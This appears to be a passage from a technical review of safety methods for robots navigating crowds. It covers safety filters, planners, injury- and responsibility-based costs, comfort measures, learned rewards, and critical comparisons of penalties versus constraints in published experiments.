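CVaR training shapes the policy before deployment but doesn't stop bad commands at run time, which is the job of a safety filter. Guo and colleagues describe a filter in which one controller proposes an action and a monitor accepts it, modifies it or replaces it with a fallback.

Many filters use a control barrier function, written $h(x)$, which is positive when situation $x$ is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative when it is unsafe. For a robot near one person, $h$ can be the gap between them. In discrete time, the filter requires

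$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\kappa)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1.$$

If $h$ starts positive and the condition holds at every step, $h$ never becomes negative. When the policy's command breaks the condition, the filter usually substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

With $\kappa = 0.2$, the gap may shrink by at most a fifth per step. If each step lasts 0.25 s and a person is standing still, the robot may approach at up to 0.8 m/s when the gap is 1 m, but only 0.2 m/s when it is 0.25 m. The robot therefore slows gradually instead of stopping suddenly at a fixed distance.

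This guarantee depends on predicting the next gap correctly. If the filter assumes a person will stand still but the person steps forward, the condition may fail even though the filter approved the command.

Sometimes no command can satisfy the condition. Suppose someone walks straight towards the robot at 1.5 m/s and the gap is 0.5 m. The next gap must be at least 0.4 m, but the person's movement alone would reduce it to 0.125 m. The robot would have to retreat at 1.1 m/s, but its top speed is 1.0 m/s. A filter could avoid this by acting earlier, but then it would block more harmless movements.

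Another objection is that a filter doesn't teach the policy anything. If the designer adds it after training, the policy may keep choosing actions that cut in front of people and the filter may keep overriding them. The robot can then end up in situations that the policy never encountered in training. Training with the filter running avoids this mismatch, but the policy may learn to rely on it.

### Learned subgoals with a planner

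Model predictive control goes further than a filter because it chooses a whole sequence of commands instead of correcting one. At each step, the planner predicts the outcomes of several sequences, picks the best sequence, executes only its first command and plans again.

Akhtyamov and colleagues show two simple ways to include people in such a planner. One adds a penalty proportional to $1/d^2$ for each person at distance $d$. The other forbids any plan in which $d$ falls below the sum of the robot's radius, the person's radius and a safety margin. Reward designers face the same choice between a penalty and a constraint, but in a planner the constraint applies to every predicted step.

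*Hierarchical Learning-Enhanced MPC for Safe Crowd Navigation with Heterogeneous Constraints* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of planner with reinforcement learning. (This is not the Liu who developed CrowdNav++.) A neural network picks one of 81 nearby points as a subgoal. A search then finds a rough path to that point through space and time, and the planner refines it into ten steps of 0.25 s. At each step, the robot's predicted position must not overlap with anyone else's. If the planner finds no valid path, the program rules out that subgoal and tries another. If every attempt fails, the robot brakes.

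The network trains with the planner running, so it learns to choose subgoals that the planner can reach. The run-time check therefore helps teach the policy, although the reward still includes a penalty of 25 for a collision. Training never succeeded without the rule that excludes unreachable subgoals.

Liu and colleagues tested their method in 500 simulated trips through a 10 m wide corridor with five pedestrians and several obstacles.

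| Method | Collision rate | Average time | Intrusions on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned subgoals with planner | 0.5% | 16.57 s | 23 |
| SAGE, the same group's earlier learned policy | 2% | 14.14 s | 111 |
| Planner with control barrier functions | 16% | 12.82 s | 761 |
| Their planner without the learned network | 17% | 11.35 s | 1,169 |

The last row suggests that the constraints alone do not explain the low collision rate. The same planner with the same ban on overlap collided in 17% of trips when it chose its own subgoals. The ban covers only predicted positions over the next 2.5 s, and braking may come too late once the robot has entered a tight spot. Liu and colleagues report that the network steers the robot away from such spots.

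In tests on a real robot with three people told to avoid yielding if they could, the collision rate was 16%, compared with 28% for SAGE. It isn't clear how these percentages arose, because the study reports 20 trials per method, which can only give multiples of 5%. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the decline from simulation to the perception system. They add that the planner ignores uncertainty about people's movements, so the robot may pass very close to them.

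### Planning first and certifying afterwards

CoCoNav, the system that Guo and colleagues built, separates planning from safety checking so that large zones around forecasts don't leave the planner without a solution. The planner first produces a path in which entering the zones adds a penalty but is not forbidden. A separate check then certifies the path only if, at every predicted step and for every tracked person,

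$$\text{gap to the forecast position} \ \ge\ d_{\text{safe}} + q + \varepsilon.$$

Here $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the required clearance, $q$ is a margin that the program adjusts online to allow for forecast errors, and $\varepsilon$ is a small reserve. If the path fails, the program checks a short list of alternatives, such as holding position, slowing down, or braking while turning. If none passes, the robot brakes anyway, and the program records that it had no certified action.

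This record lets Guo and colleagues state a guarantee that does not assume a safe fallback always exists. Over a long run, the share of steps with too little clearance is at most

$$\delta + r_T + \text{share with a missed person} + \text{share with no certified action}.$$

The designer chooses $\delta$, the target rate of forecast errors beyond the margin. If $\delta$ is 10%, the perception system misses a relevant person in 5% of steps, and the robot has no certified action in another 15%, the bound is already 30%. The remaining term, $r_T$, shrinks towards zero as the number of steps $T$ grows, but only in proportion to $1/\log T$, so going from a thousand steps to a million roughly halves it.

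The bound makes no assumption about how people walk, which answers the objection that guarantees rest on a model of people. But it may guarantee very little in a dense crowd, where few actions can be certified. The published results do not include the share of uncertified steps, so a reader cannot calculate the bound for those tests.

In every simulated setting, with 4 to 12 pedestrians, CoCoNav reached its goal in at least 80% of trials and collided in at most 10%. A planner that treated the zones as forbidden did much worse. With eight people walking towards the robot, this planner timed out in most trials and took 102 s, compared with 39 s for CoCoNav.

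Each setting had only ten trials, however, and observing no collisions in ten trials is statistically compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 26%. With eight people walking in all directions, CoCoNav's collision rate is 10% in the main comparison and 20% in a later one.

Those later trials also compared versions of the planner. A version that treated entering a zone as almost forbidden took 46.8 s on average. A version with mild penalties and no final check took 26.8 s. Adding the check raised the time to 28.8 s and the average closest distance from 0.52 m to 0.56 m. The check added little time, but an average gain of 4 cm over ten trials is also small.

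### Capping the predicted risk

*TRACER* (Hu, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) predicts how each person would respond to each plan a team of robots might follow, whereas forecasts usually treat people's movements as independent of the robot's next actions. An outside planner supplies the candidate plans. For each one, a neural network predicts a range of responses, and the program estimates the probability that any robot would come too close to each person within the next 12 steps.

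The program discards every plan whose estimated probability exceeds a cap $\alpha$ for any one person. If no plan remains, the robots brake. Otherwise, the program picks the plan with the best combination of progress, distance from people and disturbance to them. The robots execute the first few steps of that plan, and the program uses people's reactions to update its estimates of how each person tends to respond.

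The cap applies to each person and each planning round separately, so it does not directly limit the risk over a whole trip. With a cap of 5% and two people nearby, the probability of coming too close to at least one of them could be nearly 10% in a single round.

In 320 simulated episodes with three robots and two people, collisions occurred in 53.8% of episodes when each robot headed for its goal independently, and in 30.3% with TRACER. A version of TRACER that ignored people's past reactions had collisions in 29.4%, so the improvement probably came from choosing among joint plans rather than from learning about individuals.

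Hu and colleagues also ran a control in which the robots never moved, and collisions still occurred in 26.9% of episodes. Braking is therefore a poor guarantee of safety when people may walk into a stationary robot. TRACER's collision rate was higher, at 30.3%. A stationary robot completes no trips, but it avoids hitting anyone at speed, which a count of collisions does not show.

Liu and colleagues defend braking by arguing that their planner avoids collisions even without a feasible path, provided that pedestrians can react to the robot. Their argument therefore relies partly on pedestrians to prevent collisions.

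### The freezing robot

Strict limits can leave a robot with no permitted movement. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010) for planners that forecast each person's movement separately. The further ahead such a planner forecasts, the less certain its predictions become, until the zones the robot has to avoid fill the available space. The robot then stops or makes a needlessly long detour.

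A rough calculation shows how soon this can happen. Suppose each of 20 people could walk up to 2 m in any direction over the next two seconds, and the robot's and person's radii add up to 0.6 m. Each person then needs a zone with a radius of 2.6 m. The areas of the 20 zones add up to about 425 square metres, nearly three times the area of the 12 m square.

Better forecasts of each person's path would shrink the zones, but Trautman and Krause argued that this would not solve the problem. In a dense crowd, there may be no gap wide enough for the robot even if it knows exactly where everyone intends to go. People get through such crowds because they make room for each other. A robot whose forecasts leave out this cooperation will see a blocked path where a person would find a way through.

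They addressed this by predicting the movements of the robot and the people jointly. Their model, interacting Gaussian processes, gives low probability to combinations of paths that bring two walkers too close. The robot finds the most probable combination and follows its own part of it. In later trials in a university cafeteria, Trautman and other colleagues found that a noncooperative planner behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner.

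More recent evidence for modelling cooperation is weak. Hu and colleagues included two versions of SICNav, a planner that predicts how people will make way for the robot, in a comparison on 24 simulated scenes. The standard version finished 23 scenes without a collision (95.8%), while the version that instead assumed people would move at constant velocities finished 22 (91.7%).

Robots that follow hand-written rules still freeze. In the crossing test by Li and colleagues, a robot controlled by ORCA timed out in 53.9% of episodes, compared with 2.6% for GenSafeNav. Some of ORCA's timeouts may have causes other than freezing. The collision rates were similar, at 29.8% for ORCA and 26.8% for GenSafeNav, so ORCA's hesitation did not make it safer than GenSafeNav.

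Learned policies may freeze less because they can keep moving despite a small risk of collision, which is also why they sometimes hit people. A policy trained in the standard CrowdNav crowd, where the simulated pedestrians ignore the robot, should be less likely to depend on people stepping aside, but it may wait for a gap when real people would have made room.

Relying on cooperation carries the opposite risk. A robot that expects people to step aside may hit someone looking at a phone. Even when everyone steps aside, the robot may be saving time by making them swerve. TRACER therefore adds a cost for how much each plan would make people change their speed and direction. The designer still has to choose how to weigh people's effort against a faster delivery.

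## Safety defined by harm, responsibility and social norms

Penalties, cost limits and safety filters all depend on some measure of danger. In crowd navigation, that measure is nearly always geometric, based on whether the robot touched someone or how close it came. Some researchers object that geometry is the wrong thing to measure, and that enforcing geometric limits more strictly won't fix the problem. A touch may be harmless, and a robot can cause an injury to someone it never comes near.

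### From contact to injury

The discs in CrowdNav have no mass, height or anatomy, so they can't show what a collision does to a body. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) tested this in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* by driving a robot into crash-test dummies. One dummy represented an average-sized man (1.8 m, 81.5 kg) and the other a child of three to five (1.0 m, 15 kg). The robot was Qolo, a mobility device for people with lower-body disabilities. It weighs 60 kg alone, similar to a commercial delivery or cleaning robot, and 133 kg with a dummy passenger.

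They tested three speeds. The two lower speeds correspond to a slow robot hitting someone standing still, and the highest, 3.1 m/s, corresponds to a fast robot hitting someone walking towards it. They estimated the probability of injury from the measured forces and accelerations. "Serious" in the table means level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a standard ranking of injuries.

| Injury | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
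|---|---|---|---|
| Serious head injury, child | Very low | Very low | 14% |
| Serious chest injury, child, 60 kg robot | Not significant | Not significant | 32.4% |
| Serious chest injury, child, 133 kg with passenger | Not significant | Not significant | 50.8% |
| Broken shin, adult | 7.7% | 14.9% | 33.2% |

A collision cost would be 1 in every cell of this table, so it can rank the more harmful of two policies as safer. Suppose one policy hits an adult's leg on 30 trips in a thousand, always at 1.0 m/s, and another does so on 10 trips in a thousand, always at 3.1 m/s. The second has a third of the first's collision rate but would break about 3.3 shins per thousand trips, compared with 2.3 for the first.

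Multiplying contact by speed, as Chow and colleagues did, only partly captures harm, because no single power of speed fits the risks of both shin and chest injuries. Between 1.0 and 3.1 m/s, speed rises by a factor of 3.1, kinetic energy by 9.6 and the risk of a broken shin by 4.3. Over the same range, the risk to a child's chest rises from negligible to a third or a half.

Mass matters less than one might expect. At 3.1 m/s the peak force on the child's chest was 1.26 kN with the 60 kg robot and 1.27 kN with the 133 kg one. Elementary mechanics explains why. The energy available to deform two colliding bodies depends on their reduced mass,

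$$\mu = \frac{m_{\text{robot}}\, m_{\text{person}}}{m_{\text{robot}} + m_{\text{person}}},$$

which is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. For a 15 kg child it is 12.0 kg with the lighter robot and 13.5 kg with the heavier. In their simulations of head impacts, Paez-Granados and Billard likewise found that mass made little difference above 20 kg, although risks fell considerably below 10 kg.

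The two chest estimates still differ by 18 percentage points, because the heavier device compressed the chest by 27.6 mm and the lighter one by 23.4 mm. Estimates this sensitive to a difference of about 4 mm are fragile, and Paez-Granados and Billard caution that valid injury data for young children are scarce.

When a robot knocks someone over, the fall can cause worse injuries than the collision. In 7 of 14 trials with the child dummy, the impact with the concrete floor implied a more than 50% chance of serious head injury. The robot's speed had little effect on how dangerous the impact with the ground was. We don't know how often a real person would fall, because a dummy can't try to keep its balance.

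A designer could put these results into the training problem by replacing the collision cost with an injury cost:

$$C_t = \begin{cases} p_{\text{injury}}(\text{closing speed, body part, person}) & \text{at contact} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A limit on its average would then cap the expected number of injuries per trip, which is closer to what a hospital manager wants to know. But the signal is as sparse as the collision cost, and the robot cannot observe most of the signal's inputs, such as whether a person has brittle bones. According to Paez-Granados and Billard, the risk of a fracture is 1.68 times as high for men over 70 and 1.89 times as high for women over 70.

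Some of the harm also depends on the robot's hardware, which the policy doesn't control. In the same simulations, a rubber cover cut the peak acceleration of the head by up to 82%. A robot without a cover could therefore hurt people far more than a covered robot with the same policy and the same collisions.

Standards for industrial robots already set limits based on how an impact affects the human body. Paez-Granados and Billard explain that ISO 15066 restricts a robot's speed so that the force of an impact stays below a pain threshold. The corresponding standard for robots that serve the public is ISO 13482, published in 2014. In June 2026 its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval. The draft bases its requirements on the conditions of physical contact between people and robots.

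An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has separate clauses on collisions, intended physical contact, mental stress and people's awareness of the robot. For many hazards, it lists inherently safe design first, then safeguards, then information for users. A soft cover or a low top speed counts as inherently safe design and works even when the policy makes a mistake.

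### Active and passive collisions

Injury says nothing about fault, and neither does the usual collision cost. Vaglio and colleagues therefore divide contacts with people into active and passive ones. A collision is active if, at the moment of contact, two conditions hold:

- the robot is moving faster than 0.1 m/s, and
- the person it touches is within 1.5 m of it and no more than 45 degrees to either side of its heading.

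Every other contact with a person is passive. The table applies the rule to five encounters.

| Encounter | Robot's speed | Class | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot drives into a person ahead | 1.0 m/s | Active | 50 |
| Person walks into a stopped robot | 0 m/s | Passive | 3.5 |
| Person runs head-on into a creeping robot | 0.15 m/s | Active | 50 |
| Robot catches a person 60 degrees off its heading | 1.0 m/s | Passive | 3.5 |
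| Robot cuts in front of a walker and stops dead | 0 m/s | Passive | 3.5 |

The first two results are reasonable, but the other three are doubtful. Vaglio and colleagues intend the conditions to show that the robot had an opportunity to yield, but a test at the moment of contact can't establish that. Two bodies that touch are always within 1.5 m of each other, so the distance condition is always met and the result depends only on speed and direction. The creeping robot may have had no time to react, while the one that cut in caused the collision and then avoided most of the penalty by stopping.

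A simulator could assess the robot's responsibility for a collision more fully by replaying the episode from two seconds before contact and changing the robot's actions. If a different action would have prevented the collision, the robot shares responsibility for it. The designer would still have to decide how far back to start the replay, because with an early enough start the robot could avoid any collision by staying out of the room.

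A low passive penalty makes sense because Vaglio and colleagues train with simulated people who don't notice the robot. Some bumps are therefore unavoidable, and punishing them fully would teach the robot little except to stay away from people. But the penalty is 3.5 points, while running out of time loses the robot 9, so a robot that can't reach its goal loses fewer points by being bumped than by waiting until the end.

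In tests, only 0.9% of episodes with the best policy ended in a passive collision, probably because the simulated people could now see the robot and react to it. In Hu and colleagues' control, the robots never moved, so a person walking into one would always count as a passive collision.

A passive collision can hurt as much as an active one at the same closing speed. A designer who cares about both harm and blame could use two costs, with a strict limit on active collisions and a looser one on all contact. The looser limit would still discourage the robot from stopping in a doorway, where people might walk into it.

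### Harm without contact

In October 2026, bus passengers in Tallinn were hurt in an accident with a delivery robot that never touched them. According to the city's transport company, cited in ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, the robot entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light. The bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine of them were injured. The bus still hit the robot and pushed it along the road.

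The injuries may have been mostly minor. In ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, a board member of the transport company said no passenger had wanted an ambulance, although one later complained about their health. The company had also said the robot left before the police arrived. Starship Technologies, the developer, replied that the robot had waited at the kerb for about ten minutes.

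A robot-to-person collision cost for this episode would be zero. Buffers around pedestrians would probably have recorded nothing either, because the people who fell were inside the bus. A cost for hitting objects would have counted the bus the same as a wall. It could even have favored a more harmful outcome. The board member said the consequences would have been much worse if the bus had stopped more suddenly, so a harder stop might have spared the robot but injured more passengers.

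One remedy is to measure what the robot makes other people do. TRACER's cost for disturbing pedestrians partly does this. For vehicles, a simulator could run each episode with and without the robot and add any extra braking to the robot's cost. Another remedy is a cost of 1 for entering a crossing against a red light, which is easy to define and check.

Neither would necessarily have prevented this accident, because a robot that has learned never to cross on red will still cross if it doesn't recognise the red light. According to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, Starship said that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the robot. The pedestrian and vehicle signals also lined up from where the robot stood, and its light sensor wasn't working properly.

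It is also unclear how common such accidents are. Estonia's Transport Administration told ERR News that its database contained no delivery-robot accidents with human casualties, but that people may not have reported all accidents. ISO's 2024 draft of the service-robot standard excludes participation in road traffic. Estonia has its own rules, which require a delivery robot to check that it is safe to cross and to give way.

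Estonian insurers separate harm from blame more clearly than most cost functions do. A bus passenger injured in an accident involving a robot can claim from the bus's insurer, regardless of who caused the accident. The insurer then determines who was at fault and can recover the money from the robot's owner if the robot was.

### Comfort and personal distance

A robot that injures nobody can still be unpleasant to share a corridor with. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Anthony Francis and colleagues, 2023) lists safety as one of eight principles for robots among people. The others include comfort, politeness and legibility, which means that people can tell what the robot is about to do.

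Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, distinguish objective safety, which is the absence of collisions, from subjective safety, which is the feeling of being safe. To connect the feeling with something a robot can measure, they use projected time to collision. As in the ordinary time to collision, $p$ and $v$ are the person's position and velocity relative to the robot. While the two are getting closer, the projected time is

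$$t_c = \frac{\lVert p \rVert^2}{-\,p \cdot v},$$

which is the distance between them divided by the rate at which that distance is shrinking.

Suppose a robot and a person approach each other at a combined 2 m/s on parallel paths 1 m apart. Their radii add up to 0.6 m, so they won't touch, and the ordinary time to collision is infinite throughout. The projected time falls from 1.25 s when they are 2 m apart along their direction of travel to a minimum of 1.0 s when they are 1 m apart, then rises to infinity as they draw level. It therefore reflects the unease of watching a robot approach, even when the robot will miss. But neither measure detects a robot that moves beside someone at the same speed.

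Jafari and colleagues put this quantity into a social force model that steered a real robot. They compared it with a standard social force model and two remote-controlled robots, and asked pedestrians to rate comfort, smoothness, distance and speed. The new version was more comfortable than the standard one, but slower. Pedestrians found both models less comfortable than the remote-controlled robots, and the ratings suggest that smoothness was the reason. A cost based on contact, distance or time to collision doesn't measure jerky steering.

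The evidence that projected time correlates with discomfort comes mainly from earlier work on e-scooters. Jafari and colleagues say that if the same correlation holds for mobile robots, a robot could estimate nearby people's comfort as it moves.

Comfortable distance also varies between people and places. In the 1960s, the anthropologist Edward Hall put personal distance at roughly 0.45 to 1.2 m for the middle-class Americans he observed, and warned that other cultures differ. A robot trained with one fixed buffer keeps the same distance in a Tokyo station as in a Finnish village hall.

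Speed matters too. Vaglio and colleagues subtract the following amount at every step for each person whose centre is less than 0.5 m away:

$$0.15\left(1 - \frac{d}{0.5}\right)\left(1 + \frac{v}{v_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance in metres to the person's centre and $v$ is the robot's speed, so the penalty for passing at top speed is twice that for passing very slowly. The distance is surprisingly short. The robot has a radius of 0.2 m and the simulated people have a body radius of 0.4 m, so the two discs begin to overlap at 0.6 m. The simulator doesn't treat this as a collision, because it counts only contact with shoes, but it is well inside a person's personal space.

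Circles drawn around individuals also don't account for what people are doing together. Suppose two people stand talking with their centres 2 m apart, and a robot passes midway between them, 1 m from each. The buffer that Yao and colleagues use has a radius of 0.85 m for people of average size, so the intrusion is zero even though the robot has interrupted a conversation.

Disability also affects what counts as safe. A wheelchair about 1.2 m long doesn't fit inside the largest disc in *SoNIC*, which is 1.0 m across. A blind pedestrian can't see that a robot has stopped to let them pass, so silent yielding may not help them much. Someone who walks with a frame may be unable to make the quick sidestep that other pedestrians make without thinking.

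Courtesy is hard to measure directly. Vaglio and colleagues measure yielding by the share of steps in which the robot is nearly stationary while someone is in the zone ahead of it. The dynamic window approach, a classical method that repeatedly picks the best of the velocities the robot can reach, scored highest. It yielded 64.5% of the time, against 32.4% for their best policy, but it also timed out in 20.1% of episodes, against 0.7%. The researchers suspect that some of its apparent courtesy was freezing.

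### Learning the cost from people

If social norms are too varied to write down, a robot might learn them from examples. In inverse reinforcement learning, the designer supplies demonstrations of good behaviour, and the algorithm searches for a reward that would explain them.

*Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a robot and a person who meet at a narrow doorway from opposite sides. Human experts gave 15 demonstrations in a realistic simulator. A neural network receives an overhead view of the scene, both parties' past paths, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal. It assigns a reward to each cell of a 60 by 60 grid covering 6 m by 6 m of floor.

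Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. An expert who waits at the door may be respecting the person's space, or may simply know that two bodies won't fit through. The maximum-entropy method narrows the choice by assuming that people take better paths exponentially more often:

$$P(\tau) \propto e^{R(\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is a path and $R(\tau)$ its total reward. In each round of training, the program generates a path from the current reward and compares it with the expert's path over the next ten steps. The quantity that drives the update is

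$$\mu_{\text{expert}} - \mu_{\text{generated}},$$

the difference between how often the two visit each cell. The reward rises in cells that the expert visits more and falls in cells that the generated path visits more. When the visits match, this term is zero.

On a grid where every path covers a fixed number of steps, a stationary robot can look as if it is moving, so Kathuria and colleagues marked where the expert had paused for a certain time and added stops there. They also generated extra paths from nearby starting points and smoothed the reward map, because the 15 demonstrations left most of the floor unvisited. The robot learned to let the oncoming person through and avoid deadlock without a hand-written reward for yielding.

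However, demonstrations show what people do, but not which limits they would never cross. Suppose nine experts in ten wait at the door. Under the maximum-entropy rule, waiting has a reward advantage of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ over pushing ahead. If the learned reward also subtracts 0.2 for each second of delay, another 11 s of waiting would cancel that advantage, and a robot that maximises this reward would push ahead. The learned reward therefore trades manners against time, just as a hand-written penalty does.

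The problem remains if every expert waits. The demonstrations then become more probable as the advantage assigned to waiting grows, with no upper limit. The advantage stays finite because the training objective penalizes large network weights and because training stops at some point, neither of which has anything to do with people's values. The data would be the same whether all fifteen experts thought pushing past was forbidden or just not worth the trouble.

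Human behavior is also an imperfect model for a robot. Pedestrians brush shoulders in a crowd without minding, but a 60 kg robot with a hard shell shouldn't do the same.

A robot can also learn from people's judgements through preference learning, in which people compare two runs and pick the better one, and the algorithm fits a reward that predicts their choices. Vaglio and colleagues cite NaviSTAR, a 2023 system that uses preference learning to bring a robot's behaviour closer to social norms. Raters can mark down a near miss that no expert would demonstrate, but preferring one run to another doesn't show whether either is unacceptable.

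In Kathuria and colleagues' system, the robot learns a reward for socially acceptable behavior from demonstrations. The program uses this reward to produce a reference path, which it updates every 0.2 s. An ORCA controller follows the path and avoids collisions by a geometric rule.

### The case for keeping the cost simple

Someone who trains robots with distance costs can accept most of these criticisms and change very little. Distance has a practical advantage over injury, blame and comfort because the program can calculate it at every step, for every person in view, without information about their age or opinions.

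Distance is also easy to audit. Two engineers with the same log of positions will compute the same intrusion, and a regulator can check it years later. A learned reward for 3,600 grid cells, which changes whenever the person moves, cannot be checked in the same way. If the robot behaves badly, it may be hard to tell whether the reward was wrong or the policy failed to follow it.

Counting collisions is a crude measure of safety, but it can be sufficient, because a robot that never touches anyone can't injure them by impact, whatever their age and whoever is at fault. On this view, training should focus on reducing collisions, while severity and responsibility matter for investigating those that remain. The argument is weaker in a dense crowd, where some contact may be unavoidable and its severity is one of the few things the robot can still influence. It also doesn't address accidents like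 the one in Tallinn.

A robot can measure even distance only as well as its sensor allows. Many robots carry a laser scanner 10 to 20 cm above the floor, where it detects shins. Vaglio and colleagues point out that a shoe extends 20 to 30 cm forward from the ankle, below the beam. That is about the width of a 0.25 m buffer, so a robot that is at the edge of the buffer according to its scanner may be touching someone's toes. When they trained the same network with people as plain discs and tested it on simulated legs and feet, active collisions, including those with obstacles, rose from 3.3% to 24.5%.

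The crash tests suggest a compromise that keeps the cost measurable and takes its numbers from harm. In Paez-Granados and Billard's simulations, the risk of a skull fracture for children between 3 and 12 reached 5% at a closing speed of 1.41 m/s. A designer could therefore charge the robot for closing faster than that on anyone within, say, half a metre:

$$C_t = \max(0,\ v_{\text{closing}} - 1.4)$$

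When the robot moves at 1 m/s towards someone walking at 1.5 m/s, the cost is 1.1 at each step inside that distance. Stopping lowers the cost to 0.1, and the robot can remove the rest only by backing away. If the designer counted only the robot's own speed, a stopped robot would always have a cost of zero, so it would have no reason to move out of the way of a running child.

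## Whether constraints outperform penalties

A designer can add any measured quantity to training as either a penalty or a constraint. According to duality theory, both allow the same best trade-offs. But trained networks rarely reach the best policy, so one may still work better in practice. Two studies of robots in crowds, by overlapping teams, compare penalties and constraints directly. Both studies propose constrained methods.

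### The same signal as a penalty and as a constraint

For *SoNIC*, Yao and colleagues trained several versions of one robot in the standard 20-person square. They trained each version with three random seeds, for 20 million steps per seed, and tested each resulting policy on 1,250 episodes. The four versions below differ mainly in how they were trained to avoid people. All four observe the same forecasts and uncertainty radii and keep a 20-point collision penalty in the reward.

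| What training adds to the collision penalty | Collision rate | Average time | Intrusion time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.92% ± 1.18 | 13.35 s | 8.81% |
| Fixed penalty on intrusion | 5.09% ± 0.61 | 13.47 s | 6.68% |
| Constraint on collision rate | 5.71% ± 1.00 | 19.94 s | 4.74% |
| Constraint on intrusion | 2.93% ± 0.61 | 17.54 s | 2.72% |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across the three training runs. The fixed penalty equals the cost in the constrained version, so intrusion has the same weight as it would in PPO-Lagrangian with the multiplier $\lambda$ held at 1.

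Averaged over three runs, the policy with the intrusion constraint collided in 37 of 1,250 episodes and the policy with the intrusion penalty in 64. Three runs is a small sample, but the difference of 2.2 percentage points is large compared with the spread between runs. A standard t-test gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 3.5 points, so the two policies probably differ in safety.

A constraint on the wrong signal achieved little. The robot with a limit on its collision rate collided about as often as the one with no constraint and took 6.6 seconds longer to arrive, which shows that a slower robot isn't necessarily safer. Yao and colleagues conclude that constraining the collision rate directly doesn't improve safety.

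The fixed penalty on intrusion made the robot spend less time in people's way. Collisions also fell from 5.92% to 5.09%, but that drop is too small to distinguish from variation between runs. Of the three additions, only the intrusion constraint clearly reduced collisions.

### The figures in the published version

Yao and colleagues' 2025 Conference on Robot Learning paper repeats the 2.93% and 17.54 s figures but omits the policy with the intrusion penalty and the one with the collision-rate limit. The most direct evidence on penalties and constraints therefore appears only in the preprint.

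In the published abstract, Yao and colleagues claim over 3.72 times fewer collisions than earlier systems. That figure compares their collision rate of 2.93% with SafeCrowdNav's 10.91%. SafeCrowdNav is an older learned policy, so the figure measures the effect of their whole system.

In the preprint, CrowdNav++ as its developers had trained it collided in 13.20% of episodes. Yao and colleagues simplified the reward and changed other training settings, which lowered the rate to 7.33% with no constraint and no information about uncertainty. Letting the robot observe the uncertainty radii lowered it to 5.92%, adding the intrusion penalty lowered it to 5.09%, and replacing that penalty with a constraint lowered it to 2.93%.

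The new reward and training settings therefore account for 5.9 of the 10.3 percentage points gained, and the switch from penalty to constraint accounts for 2.2. If ordinary tuning can make that much difference, a penalty method tested at only one weight is a weak baseline for the constrained method.

### Comparing the policies at equal speed

The constrained policy collided less often than the penalised one but took four seconds longer to arrive. A designer could make almost any robot safer by letting it take longer detours, so we can only tell whether the constraint did more than that by comparing policies that take about the same time.

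This is possible because Yao and colleagues also trained the constrained policy with looser cost limits. Both versions of their paper report the same results. The last row repeats the fixed-penalty policy for comparison.

| Training | Collision rate | Average time | Path length | Intrusion time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit 0.4 | 2.80% | 18.52 s | 25.24 m | 2.73% |
| Cost limit 0.6 | 3.04% | 16.16 s | 22.96 m | 3.59% |
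| Cost limit 0.8 | 5.44% | 13.60 s | 20.33 m | 5.61% |
| Cost limit 1.0 | 5.68% | 13.53 s | 20.19 m | 6.62% |
| Cost limit 1.2 | 6.24% | 12.97 s | 19.45 m | 7.31% |
| Fixed penalty | 5.09% | 13.47 s | 20.02 m | 6.68% |

With a limit of 1.0, the constrained policy performs almost identically to the penalised one. The two differ by 0.06 s in time, 17 cm in path length and 0.06 percentage points in intrusion time ratio. The constrained policy collides slightly more often, but the difference is within the sampling error. This experiment therefore shows no advantage for the constraint at equal speed.

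The simplest explanation is that the limit of 0.4 pushed the multiplier above 1, so intrusion was penalized more heavily than under the fixed penalty. The robot became slower and safer, as it might have with a heavier fixed penalty. Yao and colleagues plot the average cost during training but don't report the final multiplier, so this explanation is a guess.

The evidence for it is also weak, because Yao and colleagues trained only one policy for each limit in this sweep. The policy with a limit of 0.4 took 18.52 s, while three runs with the same limit averaged 17.54 s. A difference of one second may therefore be due to chance, and new seeds could change the order of the last three limits.

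The comparison also covers only the fast end of the range. Yao and colleagues report results for one weight on the intrusion penalty, and that policy takes 13.5 s. A heavier penalty might have produced a robot that collides in 3% of episodes and takes 16 to 18 s, or one like the policy with the collision-rate constraint, which was even slower and still collided in 5.71%.

The experiment also does not test constraints without penalties. Every constrained policy keeps the hand-set collision penalty, so the results compare using two penalties with using one penalty plus a constraint.

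### What an adjustable weight might add

A multiplier that changes during training could help even if it ends at a value a designer might have guessed. In *SoNIC* it starts low, so the robot can learn to reach its goal before intrusions are penalized heavily. A heavy fixed penalty would apply from the start of training, and *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) warns that large collision penalties in dense crowds can encourage freezing.

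Yao and colleagues could test this idea with a small experiment that fixes the weight at the final multiplier from a constrained run and trains new policies from scratch. If the new policies also collided in about 3% of episodes and took about 17.5 s, adjusting the weight during training would have served only to find the right value. If they froze or collided more often, the gradual rise in the weight would itself matter.

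Yao and colleagues also report learning curves in which the constrained policy earned more reward during training than the policy with no intrusion term. This seems odd at first, because a constraint can only rule policies out, so a learner free to choose any policy should be able to earn at least as much reward.

One explanation is that the unconstrained learner learned a suboptimal policy, and the intrusion cost guided the constrained learner towards a better one. A fixed penalty on intrusion might provide the same guidance.

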